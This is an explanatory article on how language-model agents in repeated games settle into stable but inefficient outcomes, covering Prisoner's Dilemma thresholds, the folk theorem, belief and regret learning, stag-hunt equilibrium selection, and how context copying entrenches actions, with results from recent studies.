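# Stable but Inefficient Outcomes Among Language-Model Agents in Repeated Interaction

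## Repeated games and the meaning of a stable but inefficient outcome

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, chooses actions over many rounds. These agents can set prices, bargain, or draw on a shared resource, often alongside other language-model agents. When the same agents interact repeatedly, they can settle into a pattern of behaviour that persists even though a better one is available. For example, two negotiators may keep reaching deadlock, or a group may use up a shared resource that every member needs later.

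A *stable sub-optimal outcome* is a pattern of joint play that persists unless something outside it changes, even though a feasible alternative would be better for a named group. The group must be named because interests differ. For example, a high price benefits two sellers but harms their customers. Most of the terms for describing such patterns come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Nearly all of these terms predate language models, and most apply to them easily. The exception is the discount factor, which measures how much a player cares about later rounds.

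### What a language-model agent has to go on

In each round the agent receives text and returns an action. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) uses a typical setup, in which a system prompt describes the situation, the two available actions and the payoff for every combination of choices. Each round, the agent receives a report of earlier actions and payoffs and is asked to answer A or B. The game lasts ten rounds, but the agents do not know that.

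Other designs give agents less information. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulates four electricity users who share an energy reserve. Each agent sees the round number, its own demand, surplus and battery charge, and the current state of the reserve. It doesn't see who put energy in or took it out, so it cannot retaliate against a neighbour that took too much. The history an agent receives therefore limits which strategies it can follow.

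The model itself normally stays the same between rounds. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's behaviour as $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$, a probability distribution over outputs that depends on the weights $\theta$ (the numbers that training sets) and the context $c$ (the text in front of the model). Experience can change later behaviour only by changing one or the other. Most deployed agents keep their weights frozen because updating them is expensive and complicated, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026). An agent that has "learned" from a partner's betrayal usually just has a longer prompt or a note in a memory file, and deleting that text undoes the lesson. Some recent systems do update weights during deployment. Mirtaheri and colleagues tried both methods with a small model on streams of related coding, database and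 simulated-laboratory tasks. Retaining experience in the context raised mean success from 28.8% to 49.4%, and adding weight updates raised it to 51.6%. Those were single-agent tasks, not games, but they suggest that most of the adaptation can happen through the context even when the weights can also be updated.

In game theory, a *strategy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every possible history of play. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, applies this definition to language-model agents. It fits frozen models rather well because the weights, prompt, history format and sampling settings together fix the rule before the first round. During play, only the history that the rule takes as input changes.

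### The Prisoner's Dilemma, played once and played repeatedly

The *stage game* is a single round of interaction, and a *repeated game* is the same interaction played many times by players who can see past rounds. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who chooses the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
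|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through the game with these payoffs. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Mutual defection is this stage game's only Nash equilibrium.

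Mutual defection is also *Pareto-inefficient*, meaning that another outcome would make at least one player better off and neither worse off. Here, mutual cooperation would give both players 3 instead of 1. The other three outcomes are all Pareto-efficient, including those that pay one player 5 and the other 0, so an efficient outcome isn't necessarily fair. Because an equilibrium can be stable without being good for the players, *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a safety benchmark built from small games, scores stability and quality separately.

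To compare results across games one needs a number. *Welfare efficiency* is the total payoff $W$ rescaled so that 0 is the worst and 1 the best total the game allows:

$$E = \frac{W - W_{\min}}{W_{\max} - W_{\min}}$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the totals run from 2 to 6. On the rescaled measure, mutual defection scores 0, one-sided defection (a total of 5) scores 0.75, and mutual cooperation scores 1. *ToMPO* (2025), which trains language models for strategic decisions, uses a simpler ratio, the total payoff divided by the best possible total, which gives mutual defection 0.33. However, this ratio depends on where the payoff scale starts. If 10 points are added to every payoff, the ratio for mutual defection becomes 22/26, or 0.85, although no incentive has changed. The rescaled measure still gives 0. Neither measure accounts for how the players divide the total or for anyone who is not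 a player.

Now suppose the two players meet repeatedly. The *discount factor*, $\delta$, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A payoff two rounds away is weighted by $\delta^2$, so 3 points in every round forever are worth $3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = 3/(1-\delta)$. The discount factor can also be the probability that another round takes place, as in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (2026). The expected number of rounds is then $1/(1-\delta)$, or 2 at $\delta = 1/2$ and 20 at $\delta = 0.95$.

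Suppose both players cooperate until the other defects, and then defect forever. Game theorists call this rule *grim trigger*. A player who keeps to it earns $3/(1-\delta)$. A player who breaks it earns 5 at once and then faces a partner who always defects, against whom the best reply is to defect too, for 1 point per round. Cooperation holds if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

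Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ gives $3 \geq 5 - 4\delta$, which simplifies to $\delta \geq 1/2$. Checking a defection in the first round is enough, because a player faces the same choice after any run of mutual cooperation. At $\delta = 0.4$, cooperating is worth 5.0 and defecting is worth 5.67. At $\delta = 0.6$, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting is worth 6.5.

Suppose instead that both players defect in every round, regardless of what happened before. A player who cooperates once gets 0 instead of 1 and gains nothing later, since the partner will defect anyway. Permanent defection is therefore an equilibrium at every discount factor $\delta$. At $\delta = 0.6$, a pair that cooperates forever and a pair that defects forever are both in equilibrium in the same game, but the cooperating pair earns three times as much.

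The threshold of 1/2 is specific to this rule and these payoffs. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, punishes a defection for only one round and needs $\delta \geq 2/3$. At $\delta = 0.6$, a player facing it earns more by alternating defection and cooperation (7.81) than by always cooperating (7.5). The threshold is lower if two players take turns exploiting each other and punish a missed turn with permanent defection. The player whose turn it is to cooperate earns 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, worth $5\delta/(1-\delta^2)$, against $1/(1-\delta)$ for refusing, so this arrangement is stable when $\delta \geq 1/4$.

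Cooperation also depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. If they know, they will defect in that round because no later round can be affected. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) recall in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that permanent defection is therefore the only equilibrium path when the horizon is fixed and known. At least one study of language models has misapplied this result. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) scored cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against the known-horizon benchmark, although nobody had told the models the horizon. The models cooperated at rates of 0.89 to 0.95 through round 15, which looks like an error by that benchmark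 but like ordinary equilibrium play when the horizon is unknown. The revised version drops the benchmark.

The threat of punishment may also not be credible. Once someone has defected, grim trigger holds both players to 1 point per round for the rest of the game, and both would rather start afresh. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, point out that players who can renegotiate may never carry out such a punishment, and show that in many games this strictly limits the cooperation they can sustain. This concern is somewhat relevant to agents that exchange messages between rounds, since they could renegotiate.

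Nobody sets a discount factor $\delta$ inside a language model, but an experimenter can state one in the prompt or flip a biased coin after each round to decide whether the game ends. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the coin flip as the standard method. In the donation game of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), most models, especially the reasoning models, cooperated more as the discount factor rose from 0.1 through 0.5 to 0.99, but not every model did. A calculation with $\delta$ shows what an agent's situation would support, but is a weaker guide to what the agent will do.

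### The folk theorem

The two equilibria at $\delta = 0.6$ have counterparts in other repeated games. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them a higher payoff than a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. They play their part in the outcome until someone deviates, then play that stage-game equilibrium forever. Grim trigger is this strategy applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

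Fudenberg and Maskin went further. Their theorem uses each player's *minmax value*, the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold it when it responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this value is 1. Average payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them by some mixture of outcomes over time. For any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its minmax value, there is a threshold below 1 such that, at every discount factor above it, the repeated game has an equilibrium with exactly those average payoffs. The equilibrium is *subgame-perfect*, meaning that carrying out each threat is in the interest of whoever has to do it. The result holds generally for two players, but with three or more it also requires, roughly, that the players' payoffs can vary independently, so that the group can punish one member and reward the others for doing so. The proof replaces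 Friedman's endless reversion with a punishment of limited length.

Garrido-Merchán computes that two patient players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can be in equilibrium when each averages 3 points, but also when one averages 4.3 and the other 1.01. A split of 4.9 and 1.01 is ruled out only because no sequence of moves produces it. Because the range of equilibrium payoffs is so wide, Garrido-Merchán judges it almost uninformative to report that two agents "reached an equilibrium" of this game.

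The folk theorem identifies which outcomes can last, but not how likely each one is or how agents get there, and it doesn't favor efficient outcomes. Proofs that agents will find an equilibrium likewise don't establish which one they will find. Kang proves that agents who infer their partner's strategy from past play, and respond well to what they infer, eventually come close to Nash equilibrium play of the repeated game, given certain assumptions about their initial beliefs and the payoffs. This guarantees stability but not efficiency, because permanent defection satisfies the result as well as cooperation does. Which outcome a particular pair reaches depends on how the agents learn from past play, where they start and their history.

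### Four situations that look alike in a log

A record of low payoffs, round after round, fits several situations, and a remedy for one can be useless or harmful in another.

The simplest stable but inefficient outcome is an equilibrium that is bad for every player, such as permanent defection between players too impatient to sustain cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues found that the recent models they tested consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, with or without explicit reasoning. *When Agents Lie* (2026) includes a repeated Diner's Dilemma, in which friends split a restaurant bill equally and each is tempted to order the expensive dish. Its GPT and Claude agents earned 2.00 or 2.01 in each of ten rounds, while Llama agents earned between 2.96 and 3.00. We would expect steady payoffs near 2.00 if everyone ordered the expensive dish, though payoffs alone do not prove that they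 did. Retraining a single agent to be more generous does not help in this kind of equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates while the other keeps defecting sees their payoff fall from 1 to 0. Escaping the equilibrium requires changing the game, for instance by making future meetings more likely or by letting the agents make binding commitments. Of the mechanisms that Tewolde and colleagues compared, contracts with side payments and mediators who choose on the players' behalf worked best.

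Sometimes the better outcome is already an equilibrium, but the players are stuck in a worse one. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a game in which six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to fill a common pool. If the pool falls short of 120 units, there is a probability $p$ that the players lose whatever they have kept. When $p = 0.9$ and each player contributes 20, the group reaches the target and everyone keeps 20. A player who instead contributes nothing makes the group miss the target and can expect to keep 4. If nobody contributes, everyone can expect to keep 4, and a lone contributor cannot help, since even all 40 of its units would not reach 120. Both patterns are therefore equilibria. The group can move to the better one without any change to the payoffs, but enough members need a reason to switch at the same time, which a credible announcement or a shared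 signal could supply. The same reasoning applies to a patient pair that defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because at $\delta = 0.6$ the payoffs already support cooperation.

An outcome can also be good for the agents and bad for people outside the game. Let "cooperate" mean keeping a high price and "defect" mean undercutting. Two patient sellers can then keep the price high by the grim-trigger logic, without agreeing or communicating, and welfare efficiency computed over the sellers alone is 1. Suppose customers lose 5 units per round from the high price, because they pay more and some stop buying. If the sellers together gain 4 compared with mutual undercutting, the net loss is 1. Pareto-inefficiency does not capture this harm, because returning to low prices would hurt the sellers unless somebody compensated them, so the analysis has to identify the customers and count their losses. Longer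 memories, more frequent meetings and a channel for messages can all help agents escape mutual defection, but here they can help sellers keep the price high, which a regulator would want to make harder.

Finally, a pattern may persist without being any kind of equilibrium. One of the games that Lorè and colleagues ran is Harmony. Action A earns 5 against A and 3 against B, while action B earns 1 against A and 0 against B, so A is better whatever the other agent does. Yet when two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, played without messages, both agents alternated between the actions in 591 of 600 pairs. In 73.4% of those pairs they switched in step, both playing A and then both playing B, for an average of 2.5 points instead of 5. An agent that always played A would have averaged 4 against a partner that kept alternating. Ten rounds are too few to tell a settled cycle from one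 that would eventually die out, and the four models in the study are small. Still, no incentive sustains this pattern, so correcting one agent immediately raises that agent's payoff, and changing the prompt can be enough to break the pattern. Letting the agents exchange a one-sentence message before each move cut switching from 63.8% to 18.9% across all models and games, and average payoffs rose with no change to the payoff table.

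Telling a habit from an equilibrium is harder when the discount factor is disputable. The models acting as energy users in *Draining the Energy Commons* run their reserve down once demand exceeds what the reserve can replace. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed what self-interested users would do under the same conditions. With a discount factor of 0.95, such users preserve the reserve, which makes the models' depletion a mistake that each agent could profitably correct. With 0.90, they drain it much as the models did, so the depletion is roughly an equilibrium that only a rule binding the whole group would stop. The prompt asked each agent to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasted, which favours the higher discount factor, but the benchmark is an approximate equilibrium over a restricted set of policies, and the agents never received a discount factor.

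## How learning from past play selects one outcome among many

Economists have analysed several rules for learning from past play that can lead players to one of the many equilibria the folk theorem allows. Many of these rules lead to an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, but they rarely favour an efficient one.

### Forming beliefs about the other player's strategy

In *belief learning*, a player starts with a probability for each strategy its partner might be following. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every round and plays a best response to them.

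The starting probabilities can decide everything. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section with $\delta = 0.6$, and suppose each player thinks that the other follows grim trigger with probability $q$ and otherwise always defects. Against grim trigger, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5, as before. Against a permanent defector, cooperating in the first round is worth 1.5, because the player gets 0 once and then defects too, while defecting from the start is worth 2.5. Cooperation is the better start if

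$$7.5q + 1.5(1-q) \;\geq\; 6.5q + 2.5(1-q),$$

which simplifies to $q \geq 1/2$.

Two players who both start at $q = 0.6$ cooperate, and after one round each is certain that the other follows grim trigger. Two players who start at $q = 0.4$ defect, and after one round each is certain that the other always defects. In both pairs, the players predict each other correctly from then on, so nothing they observe changes their beliefs and each pair stays in its own equilibrium. If a player who starts at $q = 0.6$ meets one who starts at $q = 0.4$, the first cooperates once, gets 0, and defects from then on, so this pair also settles into mutual defection.

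Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that this kind of convergence is general. Suppose the players' initial beliefs don't rule out anything that can happen under the strategies they actually choose, a condition economists call a *grain of truth*. Bayesian updating then eventually gives them accurate predictions of future play, and players who respond optimally to those predictions end up close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Both pairs in the example satisfy the grain-of-truth condition. Convergence to Nash equilibrium therefore does not guarantee efficiency, even for players who reason perfectly.

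The grain-of-truth condition is hard to satisfy. Suppose each player believes that the other picks heads with some fixed but unknown probability in every round. Players would learn quickly if this belief were true, but each player's best response changes with what it has seen, so neither picks heads with a fixed probability. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that in many repeated games, if players optimise against sufficiently diverse beliefs, each one chooses a strategy that the other was certain it would not choose.

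*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extended the result to players who randomise and only approximately optimise. The proof pairs each strategy a player might adopt with what Nachbar calls an "evil twin", an opponent's strategy that would make the player regret its choice once it had learned to predict the opponent. If the players' beliefs include all these twins and the players can learn to predict them, no strategy that the beliefs allow is optimal. The result does not apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defection is always the better action within a round, but most games have no such action.

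Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, greatly narrowed the impossibility result by considering how the evil twin's play affects its own payoff. In one of Norman's examples, both players earn nothing when they choose the same action and something when they choose different ones. The evil twin of "always heads" also always picks heads, so both players earn nothing forever. No optimising opponent would do that, so players don't need to be able to learn it. Norman therefore requires only that players can learn the play that optimising opponents would produce. The impossibility then survives mainly in games such as matching pennies and rock–paper–scissors, where the only equilibrium is random play, and only if the players are fairly impatient.

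Norman proves that if two players in a coordination game know the maximum number of past rounds that strategies can depend on, even a uniform initial belief over such strategies can lead them close to an equilibrium. An agent that sees only a fixed window of past rounds roughly fits this description, but a language model may not start from a uniform belief.

### Agents that sample from their beliefs

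These theorems assume that players calculate a best response to everything they believe. But a language model samples its output, and in experiments its choices often don't match the probabilities it states. Kang therefore analyses a looser rule, *posterior-sampling best response*. The agent draws one hypothesis about its partner's strategy, with probability equal to its current belief in that hypothesis, and plays a best response as if it were true.

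The theorem assumes that all players see all actions and that the game is not one of those where Norman's impossibility persists. It also assumes that each agent keeps a finite list of strategies its partner might follow, and that the partner's true strategy is on the list with positive probability. As play goes on, the agent's belief must concentrate on strategies that are equivalent to the true one for choosing its next action, but the agent does not have to identify the true strategy exactly.

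The argument starts with the cost of sampling. If the agent's beliefs give probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ to the strategies on its list, then acting on one sampled strategy loses at most

$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

compared with the best response to the whole belief, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1. $D$ is the probability that two independent draws would disagree. With beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.18. Disagreement between strategies that call for the same response costs nothing, so the loss disappears as the belief concentrates. Meanwhile, the grain of truth makes the agent's predictions accurate along the path that play actually takes. The agents are then responding almost optimally to almost correct predictions, and a result of Norman's implies that their play is close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game.

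Kang correctly points out that a partner who is also learning still follows a single fixed strategy, its rule for learning and responding, even though its actions change. But this makes the assumption about the list rather demanding, because the list has to contain the partner's whole rule, including how it learns, or something equivalent to it on the path of play. A list of simple strategies such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger may not contain either.

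Many prompting methods have the model reason about only the current round. In *social chain-of-thought*, for example, the model predicts its partner's next action and then chooses the best reply to it. Kang proves that agents who do this well converge to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. They cannot be relied on to find equilibria that depend on future rewards and punishments, because their reasoning leaves these out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is the best reply whether the partner is expected to cooperate or defect, so these agents defect even at a discount factor of 0.99.

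Kang tested this with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model, playing against a copy of itself. One version chose actions directly with its reasoning switched off, and another used social chain-of-thought. The third used posterior sampling, in which the model picked a label for its partner's strategy from a list, and a program simulated candidate replies and chose the one with the highest value. The five games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Battle of the Sexes (two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes), a game of sales promotions, a game between a helper and a recipient who may shirk, and a game between a seller who can cheat on quality and a buyer. Kang ran each combination of version and game 20 times, for at least 200 rounds each, and scored rounds 190 to 200.

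| Share of scored rounds, range over the five games | Direct choice | Social chain-of-thought | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium action, payoffs known | 0–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cooperative target, payoffs known | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Any equilibrium action, payoffs learned from noisy rewards | 69.1–100% | 60.0–100% | 90.5–100% |
| Cooperative target, payoffs learned from noisy rewards | 0–10.0% | 0–15.0% | 72.7–79.1% |

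The high scores for "any equilibrium action" are weak evidence of efficiency, because mutual defection counts as a success. Direct choice failed this test only in the game about quality, where it scored 0%. The cooperative target is a better test of efficiency. For that target, the prompt described a particular cooperative pattern, including its punishments, and told the agent to expect its partner to follow it. The simpler methods still never followed the pattern when payoffs were known, and Kang concludes that they mostly settled on the one-shot equilibrium.

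So posterior sampling can sustain a good equilibrium once the prompt has specified it. The experiment does not show that agents would find that equilibrium on their own, since the prompt supplied both the target and the optimistic belief about the partner. The target is also cooperative only among the players. In the promotion game, it has two sellers take turns discounting, with a two-round price war if either breaks the pattern. Their customers might well prefer the one-shot equilibrium, in which both sellers discount in every round.

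### Learning by regret

An agent can also adapt without any theory of its partner, by checking how its own alternatives would have done. Let $a_t$ be the agent's action in round $t$ and $b_t$ its partner's. The agent's *external regret* after $T$ rounds compares its payoff with that of the best single action:

$$R_T^{\text{ext}} = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\,u(a, b_t) - u(a_t, b_t)\,\big].$$

*Swap regret* allows a more flexible comparison. It asks how much the agent would have gained from a rule $\phi$ that replaces each action with another one, for example "whenever I played Y, play Z instead":

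$$R_T^{\text{swap}} = \max_{\phi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\,u(\phi(a_t), b_t) - u(a_t, b_t)\,\big].$$

Suppose a partner alternates between left and right. Action X earns 4 against left and 0 against right, Y earns 0 and 3, and Z earns 1 and 4. An agent that plays X against left and Y against right averages 3.5. The best single action, Z, would have averaged 2.5, so the agent has no external regret. But Z earns more than Y whatever the partner does, and replacing Y with Z would have raised the agent's average to 4. Its swap regret is therefore 0.5 per round. An agent can thus pass a test for external regret while it keeps playing an action that always earns less than another. This requires at least three actions. With only two, replacing one action with the other means playing a single action throughout, which the test for external regret already checks.

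Simple algorithms keep external regret small. One of the best known, *multiplicative weights*, gives each action a weight and chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it multiplies every weight by a factor that is larger the better that action would have done in the round. With $K$ actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, a well-tuned version has expected regret of at most $\sqrt{T \ln K / 2}$ over $T$ rounds. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 59, or 0.006 per round.

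If every player's external regret per round goes to zero, the record of joint play approaches the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*. These can be described using a mediator who draws a joint action at random and privately tells each player its part. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player gains by committing to a fixed action before hearing its part. If every player's swap regret per round goes to zero, joint play approaches the smaller set of *correlated equilibria*, in which no player gains by disobeying even after hearing its part. Every Nash equilibrium of the stage game, including any inefficient ones, belongs to both sets.

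In the Prisoner's Dilemma, low regret requires the bad outcome, mutual defection. Always defecting would have earned an agent 2 more in each round where both agents cooperated, and 1 more in each round where it cooperated and its partner defected. An agent whose regret per round goes to zero must therefore stop cooperating almost entirely. Two agents who cooperate for 100 rounds each have a regret of 200, although neither has made a mistake if the other would have punished a defection. Regret holds the partner's past actions fixed, so anyone who uses it to audit a log of play has to allow for how the partner would have reacted.

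### The stag hunt and the safer equilibrium

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is hard because each player is tempted to cheat. The *stag hunt* has no such temptation, but learning can still lead to an inefficient outcome. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. A hunter who goes for hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria. When both hunt hare, each gets 1 point less per round than if both hunted stag. The welfare efficiency is then 0.6, because their total of 6 is 60% of the way from the lowest possible total, 3 (one hunts each animal), to the highest, 8.

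A hunter who thinks the other will choose stag with probability $p$ expects $4p$ from stag and 3 from hare, so stag is worth choosing only if $p \geq 3/4$. A hunter with no idea what the other will do sets $p$ at 1/2 and expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare. Two agents that start multiplicative weights with equal weights on stag and hare have the same expected payoffs. Both therefore shift towards hare, which makes stag even less attractive in the next round.

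Stag is the *payoff-dominant* equilibrium because it gives every player a higher payoff. Hare is the *risk-dominant* one because it is safer when a player is unsure what the other will do. In a symmetric game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where a player loses more by deviating alone. Here, a hunter loses 1 point by deviating alone from the stag equilibrium and 3 by deviating alone from the hare equilibrium.

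The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure if the players choose only between grim trigger and permanent defection. The calculation at the start of this section generalises to any discount factor above 1/2. Grim trigger is worth trying if the partner follows it with probability at least

$$q^* = \frac{1-\delta}{3\delta - 1}.$$

This threshold is 0.69 at $\delta = 0.55$, 0.5 at $\delta = 0.6$ and 0.06 at $\delta = 0.9$. Cooperation can be an equilibrium once $\delta$ reaches 1/2, but it is the safer choice only when $\delta$ exceeds 0.6. Between these values, agents have a sound reason to avoid cooperating even though it can be a good equilibrium.

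Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, modeled a population in which strategies that currently do well spread, but players occasionally switch at random by mistake. For symmetric games with two actions and two strict equilibria, they found that the population ends up at the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run. Peyton Young reached the same conclusion that year for players who respond to a sample of recent play. An outcome is *stochastically stable* if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as mistakes become vanishingly rare.

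When $N$ agents meet at random in the stag hunt and more than a quarter of them hunt hare, hare is the better choice for everyone else. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) derives the number of mistakes needed to move the group from either action to the other in a general two-action game. With the stag hunt's payoffs, about $N/4$ mistakes are enough to move the group from stag to hare, but moving it back takes about $3N/4$.

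This asymmetry is stronger under the *logit* rule, which Mohammadi and colleagues also study, where the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the payoff lost. The first agent to try stag among hare hunters loses 3 points, while the first to try hare among stag hunters loses only 1. Adding up these losses along each path makes hare nine times as hard to leave as stag, compared with three times under uniform mistakes.

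Long-run selection can be extremely slow, however. Suppose that each of 20 agents chooses the better action given the shares of stag and hare in the previous round, chooses stag when the two are equally good, and independently picks the wrong action with a fixed probability. Then 6 simultaneous mistakes are enough to move the group from stag to hare, and 15 are enough to move it from hare to stag. The average waiting time for each switch can be calculated from the binomial distribution.

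| Probability of a mistake | Rounds until the group leaves stag | Rounds until the group leaves hare |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 89 | about $10^{11}$ |
| 1% | about 29 million | about $7 \times 10^{25}$ |

At a mistake rate of 10%, the theory predicts the outcome well. The group soon settles on hare and in practice never leaves it. At 1%, the group stays wherever it started for longer than almost any deployment would last, so the outcome depends much more on the first few rounds than on stochastic stability. Making agents more reliable therefore makes both good and bad conventions last longer.

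Waiting times also depend on who meets whom. If the agents sit in a ring and meet only their two neighbours, an agent with one hare-hunting neighbour expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, so it switches to hare. Two adjacent hare hunters can therefore convert the whole ring, however large it is. Stag hunting does not spread from an adjacent pair in this way, because each of the two still has a neighbour who hunts hare.

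The result also depends on mistakes being equally common in both states. Suppose the 20 agents err 10% of the time when everyone hunts hare, perhaps because they are exploring, but only 0.1% of the time when everyone hunts stag. The group then leaves hare about 250 times as readily as it leaves stag, so the efficient outcome prevails in the long run. Language models are unlikely to make mistakes at a uniform rate, because their actions depend on the prompt and the history.

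The outcome also depends on the agents' attitude to risk. Mohammadi and colleagues replace expected payoff with a measure that gives extra weight to good or bad results, depending on a parameter $\beta$. Risk-averse agents select the equilibrium with the better worst case, and sufficiently risk-seeking agents select the payoff-dominant one. In this stag hunt with uniform mistakes, their formula gives a switch at $\beta \approx 0.61$, where an agent values a coin flip between 4 and 0 as highly as a certain 3. That requires a strong taste for risk, so moderately risk-seeking agents still end up with hare.

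Finally, it is doubtful that copies of one model make errors independently. If all 20 agents read the same text and a shared error makes them all switch once in 1,000 rounds, the group moves from hare to stag after about 1,000 rounds instead of $10^{11}$, and moves from stag back to hare just as often.

### When a few models guide many players

Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Really Playing?*, extend this dependence by treating the model's provider as the real player. In their setup, a few providers each advise a large population of clients, who meet at random and follow the advice. A provider's payoff is the total payoff of its clients. Nobody knows which provider advised the other people in an encounter.

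In a one-time encounter, shared advice matters only when a provider advises people in more than one role. Its clients then sometimes meet each other, and it considers the effect on both. Shaki and colleagues give the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets −2 if both cooperate and −4 if both defect, while a lone cooperator gets −5 and the defector gets 0. A provider with 90% of the clients tells them to cooperate, because they mostly meet each other. A provider with 10% tells its clients to defect. The large provider's clients average −2.3 and the small one's −0.4. Both groups do better than they would under universal defection, but the small provider's clients do best because they exploit the cooperation of the large provider's clients. A large share is an advantage in other games, such as one that rewards whoever sides with the majority.

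A folk theorem for providers has been proved for repeated encounters, with a heist by a planner, a burglar and a driver as the example. Investigators question all three, and each suspect must name one of the other two. If each is named once, the evidence is inconclusive and all three get 0. If two name the same person, that person gets −2.1 and the other two get 1 each. Each of three providers advises 80% of the people in one role and 10% in each of the other two.

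The providers can arrange for everyone to get 0 by having the planner name the burglar, the burglar name the driver and the driver name the planner. This is not an equilibrium of the one-shot game, because the planners' main provider can do better by telling its planners to name the driver instead. Its planners then get 1 each, and the provider gains 0.712 after counting the effects on its few burglars and drivers. If the game is repeated, the other providers can punish it by telling all their burglars and drivers to name the planner. This holds the provider to at most −0.587, so a patient provider would rather keep to the arrangement.

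Nobody can see who deviated. If 1% too many burglars name the planner, any of the three providers could be responsible, since each advises some burglars. In the proof, the providers are therefore examined one at a time. The examined provider occasionally makes a test move at a random moment, so the others cannot foresee it. If another provider is deviating often, one of its deviations will probably coincide with a test, and the combined shift will be too large for the examined provider to have caused alone. The examination then moves on to the next provider. If no such shift appears but deviations are more frequent than the tests alone would produce, the others punish the examined provider for a fixed period.

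If providers are patient enough, this scheme brings payoffs arbitrarily close to 0, and no provider can gain more than a small amount by departing from it. Payoffs of 0 are efficient for the three roles, because their payoffs sum to −0.1 in every other outcome. The victims of the heist would object to this outcome, because the investigators convict nobody.

The theorem also applies to outcomes that are much worse for the clients, as long as each provider gets more than the minimum the others could force on it. It shows only that such outcomes are possible. Shaki and colleagues did not test any language models, and the scheme requires providers to agree on the order of examinations, the length of each block and the size of the punishment. The proof gives no reason to think that providers would learn such a scheme from past play.

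## How memory and messages keep language models in the same pattern

The learning rules in the previous section treat past play as evidence about the other player. For a language model, past play also affects the next action more directly, because the agent's own earlier actions are part of the text that the model continues. If seeing an action in the record makes the agent more likely to repeat it, each repetition lengthens the record and makes the action more likely still.

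In a toy model, such a loop can fix an agent on one action even when payoffs don't affect its choices. Suppose an agent chooses between A and B with probabilities proportional to the squares of their counts in the record, which starts with one of each. The first choice is equally likely to be A or B. If it is A, the agent chooses A again with probability 4/5, then 9/10, then 16/17. The probability that it never switches from its first action is about 54%, and even if it does switch, it eventually settles on one action for good. Since payoffs play no part in the rule, the agent settles on the worse action half the time.

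### When a recorded action becomes a precedent

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, measured this kind of copying in a case where it is clearly a mistake. A model playing Sokoban, Connect Four or Othello makes a bad move, and the program running the game adds the move and a failure message to the transcript before asking again. If $C$ is the context before the attempt and $a$ the failed move, the *corrective gain* of the record is

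$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C + \text{record of the failure}).$$

A useful record of a failed move makes that move less likely, which gives a positive $G$. Averaged over eight small models, $G$ was −1.38 per token (a token is a short piece of text), so each token of the failed move became about four times as likely. Replacing the failure message with a neutral "Move received" produced nearly the same increase, so almost all of the effect came from the move's presence in the text.

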